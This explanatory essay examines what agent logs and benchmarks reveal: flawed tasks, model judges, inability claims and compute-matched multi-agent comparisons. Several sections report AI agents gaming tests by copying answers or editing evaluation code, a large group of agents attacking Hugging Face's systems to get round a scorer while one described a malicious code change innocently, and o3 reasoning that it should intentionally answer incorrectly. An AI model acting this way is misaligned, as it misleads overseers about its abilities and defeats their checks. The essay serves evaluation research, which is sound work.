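The researchers began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these tasks to write a rubric for telling an agent's mistake from a fault in the task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to failed runs, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

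The researchers judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. One key required a cancellation that the policy prohibited, so an agent that followed the policy failed. When they dropped the flawed tasks, the models' average pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

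If the 20.8% covers all 50 tasks, the average for the dropped tasks follows from the other two. Fifty tasks at 20.8% make 1,040 points in total, and the 25 remaining tasks at 40.0% make 1,000. That leaves 40 points for the 25 dropped tasks, an average of

40 / 25 = 1.6%.

Tasks that nearly every agent fails provide almost no information about which agents are better. That is a good reason to drop them, but it doesn't show that the agents would pass repaired versions. If they scored 40% on the repaired tasks, the benchmark's true average would be 40%, but if they scored 10%, it would be 25%. To find out which is closer, someone would have to repair the tasks and run the agents on them again. The claim that the benchmark hid nearly half of the agents' capability depends on that experiment, which hasn't been run.

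The rubric also required the models to stop as soon as they saw that a run had passed, so they could find only tasks where good work failed. Bad work may pass some of the 25 remaining tasks, in which case even 40% is too high.

The same logs also showed how agents respond to pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated passenger pushes for something that the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. However, 13 tasks are a small sample, and under the rubric, a violation counted as the result of persuasion if the agent granted a request after the passenger had pushed for it. An agent that misunderstood the policy from the start might have granted the request anyway. Running the same requests without the pressure would separate the two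 explanations.

### Who checks the model that reads the logs

Kirgis and colleagues discuss two objections to using a second model to judge an agent. The second model may need a third to judge it, and so on, and the money might be better spent on running more tasks. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that makes a poor agent can still be a decent reader. A reader also goes through each log only a few times, whereas the agent must process its growing history at every step.

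The researchers' own data only partly support this. By their verdicts, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed τ-Bench tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Dropping every task that GPT-5 flagged would have removed nearly half of the sound tasks. Either model would have been useful as a first pass before human review, since neither missed more than two flawed tasks.

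Human judgment ends the regress only to the extent that reviewers agree. A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Since both teams flagged about half the tasks, they would have agreed on about 25 by chance.

Mohl and colleagues tested model readers on a wider range of benchmarks. They wrote prompts for finding four kinds of fault: answers the agent could access, broken tools, tasks with easily guessed answers, and unclear answer formats. They froze the prompts and compared the results with human labels on 742 held-out transcripts. The readers found confirmed faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people were unlikely to notice in a random check. The readers also missed some faults, and their performance varied considerably with the benchmark, the kind of fault and the model. The people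 labelling the 742 transcripts could see the readers' output, which may have increased agreement between the two.

A reader that misses half the faults can still help rule out a high fault rate if it reads enough logs. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a certain fault. The chance that the reader finds it in any one transcript is then 2.5%, and the chance that it finds none in 120 independent transcripts is

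(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^120 ≈ 4.8%.

Finding nothing in 120 transcripts would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 5%. If readers catch 80% of the faults, about 75 transcripts are enough. Mohl and colleagues get the same sample sizes. The calculation fails if readers can't recognise one form of the fault, because reading more transcripts won't help them find it.

Model-assisted reading can cover large collections of logs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project, collected 21,730 agent runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, and model-assisted reading found problems that a table of pass rates would not have shown. According to Mohl and colleagues' summary, a bug leaked data to one of the τ-Bench agents, and many failed runs involved a broken instruction.

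### Scores that agents earn by a shortcut

Agents have found many ways to pass a test without doing the task it is meant to test. Kirgis and colleagues list web agents that found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents that found the repaired version of a program in its version history. Others edited the evaluation code so that it reported success.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not exist. An agent that copies a fix from the version history has shown that it can search a repository, but not that it can fix a bug nobody has fixed yet, which is what most people want from it. Their argument is a reply to people who accept shortcuts on the principle that "a win is a win", since finding an unforeseen route to the goal takes skill and a customer may not care which route the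 agent took.

The objection is stronger when the shortcut will also be available when the system is used. In one task from AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, an agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list of numbers in order. The agent submitted a well-known published solution and received full marks. An engineer would probably do the same, and would be right to do so. The run is good evidence that the agent can supply a known design, but very weak evidence that it can discover a new one.

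Kirgis and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee everything an agent will try over a long task, and the range of shortcuts auditors have already found supports their doubt. They accept that a designer could, in theory, make log analysis unnecessary by closing every shortcut in advance.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a test's procedure valid if an agent can't earn the score without the intended capability. In their audit, they check whether the test exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent got credit as a result. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but then submits its own work, the file didn't affect the score. A score can also be misleading when the agent did nothing clever, for example when faulty grading software gives full marks to an empty submission.

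The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The highest rate of misleading scores was in Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks, where 331 of the 494 passing runs (67%) had a misleading score. In most of these, the agent had found the paper the task was based on and copied its solution. Frontier Science had 960 runs in total, so misleading passes made up about 34% of all attempts. For five other benchmarks, the audit covered only runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

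A model judged whether each run had used a shortcut. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had also labelled, 94% of its flags were correct, and it caught 76% of the runs that had copied a source. It also flagged two of the 12 runs that had derived the answer honestly. The 94% was so high partly because most runs in the sample had copied. On a benchmark where copying is rare, most flags from a model with the same error rates would be wrong.

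Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut on a score as

G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. They could calculate G for five cases.

| Case | How the agent got the credit | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, grading | A loophole in the grading software | 0.859 |
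| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback during the task revealed hidden information | 0.835 |
| Causal-discovery probe | The order of the variables gave away which caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science subset | The agent found and copied the source paper | 0.447 |

The causal-discovery case shows that a shortcut can look ordinary. The task was to work out from data which variables influence which others, but the software that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that considered only earlier variables as possible causes scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without that restriction. The program opened no secret files and broke no explicit rule. An auditor had to know how the software generated the data to see that the score didn't measure causal inference. The researchers built this case themselves as a probe, so it shows that such shortcuts can work but not how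 often agents find them.

Shao and colleagues don't generalise from the five gaps to benchmark averages. They could calculate a gap only where somebody had found a shortcut and had a score to compare it with, which biases the sample towards large, obvious effects. The effect on an average also depends on how often agents use the shortcut. If a shortcut adds 0.6 to a run's score but works in only 5% of runs, it raises the average by 0.03. That could still reverse the ranking of two systems with similar scores, particularly if only one uses the shortcut.

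### What records can show about motive

The Hugging Face incident also shows how much harder it is to establish why agents did something than what they did. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into test software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

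The number of messages comes almost directly from the copy of the board. The number of attackers requires more interpretation, since someone has to decide what counts as joining in, and METR used AI for much of the reading. But two investigators who disagreed about the figure of 700 could resolve it by agreeing on a definition and rechecking the records.

METR is more cautious about motive, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automated scorer worked, not a wish to steal answers. Good evidence supports this reading. The agents had already worked out how to produce the strings they needed, so they had little reason to steal them. They also believed, wrongly, that a model would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained by the wrong method. They frequently wrote about ways around that check in their messages and reasoning.

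Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. Agents also wrote about wanting to help their peers, and some may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Agents could have had several of these motives at once, or different agents could have had different ones. Even a single agent's behavior can be hard to interpret. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. Its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

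Written reasoning helps here, but it can leave out the influences that matter. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to select and summarise much of this reasoning, because the transcripts were too long to read. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change an innocent description. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledge that they largely had to defer to it.

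An experiment could separate the possible motives by changing the circumstances each depends on. If the agents attacked to learn about the scorer, telling new agents exactly how scoring works should make an attack less likely. If they mainly wanted to help one another, that information should matter less than whether other agents are asking for help. METR couldn't run such a test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI restricted access to it after the incident.

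### From an incident to a propensity

Estimating a system's propensity to do something from logs requires counting both the runs in which it had the opportunity and the runs in which it took that opportunity. Suppose an agent copies a hidden answer file in 6 of 300 runs, or 2%. If it noticed the file in only 40 runs, it copied the file 15% of the time when it had the chance. The 15% rate is a better guide to what the agent would do where such files are easy to find.

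In the Hugging Face records, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board usually had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% describes agents already in that situation. They were also reading each other's messages, and hundreds changed course after one of them found a way in. Because their decisions were not independent, the incident is closer to one observation of a large group than to 533 observations of how a single agent behaves.

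METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation of an incident should cover such questions and estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It would include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs, which can't be done from the incident's logs alone.

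Researchers can study propensities more systematically by setting up the opportunity themselves. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies, many of this kind, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. The review covers eight properties that could contribute to it. Some are mainly propensities, such as self-preservation, and others are mainly capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to new machines.

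Three of the reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold in real use. A study rated "insufficient" on any of these counted as speculative. The review's overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. Six properties received the same verdict, including strategic deception and reward hacking (earning a reward through a shortcut). The evidence on self-copying was speculative, with two studies supporting opposite conclusions. The evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against models having it.

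These verdicts depend on how strictly the raters scored. Stricter scoring would have changed the verdict on situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results.

No study rated highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. Most of the experiments took place in artificial settings, where a model may deceive because the prompt resembles a story about deception. Uuk and colleagues note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. The review also covers only systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so it doesn't include the models behind the Hugging Face attack. That attack is better evidence than a laboratory scenario that such behaviour can happen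 outside the laboratory, because it had a real target and nobody staged it. But in laboratory studies, researchers can change one condition at a time and count how often the behaviour follows. Without such counts, nobody can say how often a similar group of agents would do the same again.

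## What a failed test shows

A log can show that an agent failed a task, and often the step where it went wrong. Showing that the agent can't do the task takes much more evidence. Developers do sometimes claim that a model can't do something, for example when they argue that it is safe to release because it lacks some dangerous ability.

A single success shows that a system can sometimes do a task, provided the system didn't cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it has tested for cheating in evaluations attempted to cheat. Once a tester has ruled out cheating, later failures can show only that the system is unreliable.

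Failures are harder to interpret. A capability is what a system would succeed at if it tried, so a failure counts against a capability only to the extent that the system was attempting the task and had what it needed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, makes the similar point that we can infer a model lacks an ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having the ability. For example, models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is weak evidence that they can't count.

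An agent's failure can have many more such explanations. Kirgis and colleagues found that in many evaluations, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks. In one cybersecurity evaluation, some models refused outright and others quietly stopped engaging, and the scoring counted both as failures. The fault can also lie in the test, as with the unit tests that reject good patches and the flawed tasks in τ-Bench.

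### How much repeated failure rules out

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ten failures in ten attempts give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 26% on the success rate, so a system that succeeds a quarter of the time could still produce them. It takes 59 straight failures to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

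For large n the bound is close to 3/n. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects models' reasoning, uses this rule with 128 attempts, which gives a bound of about 2.3%, and treats tasks with success rates below that as effectively impossible. That may be reasonable for studying training, but not for judging misuse. A system with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. Someone who could run it 500 times and recognise a success would have a 99% chance of getting at least one.

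The formula assumes independent attempts, but a single fault, such as a missing file, can make every attempt fail. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault of this kind would defeat even a capable system. A capable system would then have at least a 10% chance of failing every time, so no number of failures can favour inability by more than 10 to 1. Unless they look for the fault, a tester who started out 50% confident that the system was capable can't get below about 9%, however many times they repeat the test.

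### What better elicitation has changed

Elicitation is the effort put into getting a system to show its best performance. Results on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data, show how much elicitation can change a score. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Manual checks then found eight tasks on which the grading had rejected correct work, and one that nobody could pass because a dataset was no longer online. Correcting these problems raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

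A scaffold that raises one model's score can lower another's. The older Opus 4.1 did almost ten points better with the standard scaffold than with Claude Code. A tester who keeps using the scaffold that worked best for last year's model may therefore mistake a poor fit between the scaffold and the new model for a lack of ability.

Token budgets also affect test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. For short cybersecurity tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The table includes both sets of results and a repair by Transluce that Kirgis and colleagues describe.

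| Change to the test | Test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Different scaffold | CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | 42% to 78% |
| Repaired grading, impossible task removed | CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 | 78% to 95% |
| Missing software packages installed | A cybersecurity evaluation | Up 10% |
| 1 million to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath | Up 11.7 points |
| 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Up 11.9 points |
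| 16 million to 30 million tokens | SWE-Bench Pro | Up 0.3 points |
| 16,000 to 10 million tokens | HealthBench (medical conversations) | Up 0.3 points |
| 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | About 2 hours to 14 hours |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on it and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. AISI's post gives a much larger gain for software engineering, about 25%, because it measures from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the largest budgets in common use, and on SWE-Bench Pro those budgets already captured nearly all the improvement.

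Some of the gains also depend on help that a user may not be able to give. The study counted a run as a success if any of its submissions, up to 999, was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 when it didn't. A user who doesn't know the answer can't provide that feedback, but a programmer with a good set of tests can, so the higher figure may be the right one for code.

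A fixed token budget is particularly misleading about long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10, which is cheap for one attempt but adds up over many tasks and repeats.

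### A 32-step test that models stopped failing

AISI also tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

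Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs, so its true completion rate could still have been as high as 26%. The comparison with Mythos Preview, which completed three of ten, is also weak evidence by itself. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would have had all three completions about 10% of the time. The average step counts, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, add useful information.

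A long run of failures on a whole task is a poor guide to how the next model will do. Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent has the same independent chance of completing each of 32 steps. Raising that chance from 90% to 98% raises its chance of finishing the task from 3% to 52%, but a record of passes and failures on the whole task would show almost no change until late in that improvement.

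No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had run a thousand attempts capped at 10 million tokens and all had failed, the formula would have given an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. That bound would have been correct for the capped setup but would have badly understated what Mythos Preview could do with 100 million.

Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's second simulation, which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in a part of the test that involved ordinary IT. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 runs.

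### A trial that found no significant difference

Some claims of inability are about what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with complex laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

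The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the language-model group did this (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

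A result is statistically significant if it would be unlikely had the models made no difference. When only nine people finish, hardly any result would be that unlikely. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, and their result's interval includes even that ratio. They calculate that with so few completions, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

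Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

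The trial shows that most beginners with a mid-2025 model would not have finished under these conditions. Of the 77 people in that group, 4 finished, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the completion rate is only about 13%. The evidence for this claim is much stronger than the evidence that the models made no difference.

The result is also about beginners. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to one. Their poor use of the models is relevant to whether a beginner could do the work with a model's help, but it is weak elicitation if the question is what the models could contribute in expert hands.

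Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August 2025. Many struggled with cloning because the models gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A later model that makes fewer of these errors could remove that obstacle, and the trial can't show how beginners would do without it. The researchers say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Later models might still give beginners little help, since much of the difficulty was in manual work and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Finding out requires another trial, preferably with more participants or easier tasks, so that more people finish.

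### When the system may know it is being tested

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, and may even fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and wrote in its reasoning that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". A single trace like this shows that deliberate failure can happen, but it can't establish how often it does.

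Awareness of the test is harmless if the model still tries its best. If it leads a capable model to hold back, that single cause can produce any number of failures, just as the missing file can, so repeating the test can't rule it out. Deliberate failure becomes a more plausible explanation as models get better at telling tests from real use.

If a developer replies that its model lacks the awareness needed to do this, the evidence is usually another set of failed tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one such argument, in which Google DeepMind used failures on 11 tasks as evidence that a model had too little awareness of its own situation to scheme. The review does not count the failures as 11 independent pieces of evidence. It finds moderate support for the claim that current models don't reliably show the behaviours tested, but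 only weak support for the claim that they lack the underlying awareness, which could appear in ways the tasks didn't cover.

### What would support a claim of inability

A tester who wants to claim that a system can't do a task should first try hard to make it succeed. That means giving it working tools and a suitable scaffold, removing refusals where possible, and raising the budget until the results stop improving. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget, so a low budget probably doesn't explain their remaining failures there. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different scaffold might still help.

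The test also needs a positive control, a case where success is known to be possible and the harness should record it. A person or a stronger system can complete the task with the same tools and submit the result through the same grader. On CORE-Bench, this would have exposed the task with the missing dataset, and probably some of the grading errors. The tested system should also pass an easier version of the task, to show that it can use the tools. A positive control protects much less against deliberate failure, since a model could pass the easy version and deliberately fail the hard one.

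Once those checks are done, sixty failures in sixty independent attempts put the success rate below about 5% for that model, scaffold and budget. The claim has to state all three because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a capability claim without them is a claim about a testing configuration. It also has to give the exact model version. "Mythos Preview can't complete AISI's second simulation" was accurate for the April runs, but a newer version under the same name had completed it by May.

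## Comparing systems that are given the same compute

A larger compute budget can make one system look better designed than another. Imagine a product in which five copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. It scores 72% on a test where one copy answering once scores 67%. The company selling the product credits the discussion, but the product also calls the model ten times per question instead of once.

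Extra calls can raise a score without any discussion. The usual method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the most common answer is used. If a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time, a vote over five answers is right 68% of the time and a vote over 25 about 85% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If it is right only 40% of the time, a vote over five is right 32% of the time. The company would have to compare its product with a vote to find out what the discussion added.

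### What can be held equal

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes rules for comparing systems that are given the same compute. It lists six resources that a tester can match: thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning), total tokens read and written, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers.

No comparison can equalise all six resources. If five agents work in parallel for a minute, a single agent needs about five minutes to write as much as they do together. If the tester gives the single agent only one minute, it writes about a fifth as many tokens. Agents in a debate also read one another's answers, so they read more than agents that only vote, even when both groups write the same amount. The tester therefore has to choose which resources to match, and should do so before seeing the results.

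The systems don't have to use exactly equal resources for a comparison to be informative. Suppose a team of agents costs $1 per question. If a vote costing 60 cents scores as well as the team, the team's design has no advantage over simpler uses of the same money. If the 60-cent vote scores worse, the result is unclear, because the missing 40 cents might explain the difference. If a vote costing $1.20 still scores worse, that is evidence for the design. In general, a baseline can rule out a gain if it uses no more of the chosen resources than the system being tested, but it can support a gain only if it uses at least as much. Even then, the gain is only over that baseline, and a cleverer way of spending $1.20 might do better. The scores also need to differ by more than chance would explain.

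The raw difference between a team's score and a single run's score splits into two parts. Let f be the best score that any system without communication between its runs could get from the team's budget. Then

team − single run = (team − f) + (f − single run).

The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra compute. Nobody knows f exactly, so testers use the score of a good baseline within the compute budget instead. Since f is at least that high, the calculation gives an upper limit on the coordination effect.

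### Debating and voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. Five agents answered each question, then revised their answers in two rounds, each time after seeing what the others had said. A vote over the final answers decided the result.

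Averaged over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670, debate 0.715 and a plain vote over five samples 0.747. Debate beat the single run by 0.045 and lost to the vote by 0.031. Using the vote's score for f, extra compute contributed at least 0.076 and coordination at most −0.031 (both from unrounded scores). The vote used the answers that the five agents gave before they started debating, so the debate used all the compute that the vote did, plus two more rounds. These results rule out an average gain from coordination in this debate.

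The gap varies a lot across the 14 combinations. About two thirds of the average gap comes from the two arithmetic results. Qwen, for example, scored 0.76 on arithmetic after debating and 0.99 by voting. Without arithmetic, the average gap would be about 0.012. Debate scored higher than voting in six combinations, by less than 0.03 each time, but those results can't establish a gain from debate because voting used much less compute. The paper also gives no margin of error for the voting and debate scores.

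A fair test of a claimed gain would give the vote as many tokens as the debate. Take K agents who answer in T rounds, counting their first answers as a round, and let r be the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. All the agents together make KT calls. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate then uses as many tokens as

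k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The imaginary company's product should therefore face a vote over 20 answers, not five or ten. Choi and colleagues don't count the first answers as a round, so T is 3 for their two-round debate, and with the same r it would use as many tokens as 35 samples.

Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent keeps a tally of answers, adding one for each answer it sees, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally. Say an agent's tally is three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. A peer with the same belief gives the right answer 60% of the time, which raises the agent's belief to 4/6, and the wrong answer 40% of the time, which lowers it to 3/6. The agent's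 expected belief after seeing the peer's answer is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 60%, the same as before. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments. If right answers tended to come with better arguments, and agents noticed, their average accuracy would rise from round to round. In the experiments it stayed roughly flat, so these models apparently gained little from each other's arguments. Accuracy did rise when the researchers made agents keep any right answer they had reached. This raised Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds from 0.50 to 0.68, but it requires the answer key, so it isn't usable in practice. Versions that instead nudged agents towards the majority answer raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 0.73 to 0.76, slightly below the 0.77 it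 got by voting.

Many other reported gains have disappeared against stronger baselines. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies and found 123 cases in which a team beat a single run and could also be compared with a baseline that used several samples. In 53 of them (43%), the team did not beat the stronger baseline. Only 15 of those 53 leads over a single run were larger than chance would easily explain, so many were doubtful to begin with. The 43% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations.

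### Equal thinking budgets

Besides a vote, a team can be compared with one agent that uses the whole compute budget on a single, longer line of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this on questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace. The questions came from FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

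A single agent received the full budget of thinking tokens, while a team had to divide the same budget among its agents. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers solved them in order, and a final call combined their results. In the parallel team, agents with different roles, such as solver and sceptic, worked on the whole question at the same time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and two data sets.

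| Budget (thinking tokens) | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens is less impressive than it looks. Tran and Kiela say that this budget is too small for either kind of system to reason usefully. About half of the sequential team's lead comes from one result, Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the team scored 0.654 and the single agent 0.368. According to Google's token counts, the team exceeded the budget there, using 281 thinking tokens, while the single agent used 84.

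With budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average score, but at 10,000 its lead over debate and parallel roles is tiny. The budget was a maximum, and single agents usually stopped well below it. On MuSiQue with a maximum of 10,000, the DeepSeek-trained model scored 0.417 alone, using 724 thinking tokens on average, and 0.360 in a debate that used 2,506. Because the single agent scored higher while using fewer tokens, this result is good evidence against a gain from debating.

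Differences in token use also make the results hard to interpret where a team scored higher than a single agent. With a 5,000-token ceiling, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.470 on MuSiQue by debating and 0.419 alone, but the debate used about three times as many reported tokens. When a prompt encouraged the single agent to analyse the question for longer, its score rose to 0.455, and it still used less than half as many tokens as the debate.

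Gemini's token counts are hard to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran as a single agent on MuSiQue with a ceiling of 10,000 thinking tokens, the service reported an average of 1,687, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The reported count may include hidden reasoning. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the budget they requested, which was the only amount they could control. A few of their 95% intervals don't contain the corresponding score, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.

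### Where several agents may help

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Agents write their messages to each other from the information they started with. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing that information can't add anything about the right answer. A perfect reader of all the documents would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of somebody's notes on them. The argument doesn't cover models that read imperfectly, and it gives no reason to favour a single agent that lacks some of the documents.

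To test the effect of imperfect reading, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens, the single agent scored 0.234 and the sequential team 0.221. With 70% masked, the team scored 0.231 and the single agent 0.220. Replacing tokens with random ones produced a clearer reversal, possibly because working in steps helps filter out misleading text. The single agent stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences instead. These are small effects in one model, and few real documents are as badly damaged as those on which the team did better.

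When agents hold different evidence, communication can add information that no single agent has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four facts, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other facts, which together favoured the right one.

| Method | Share of 200 puzzles solved |
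|---|---|
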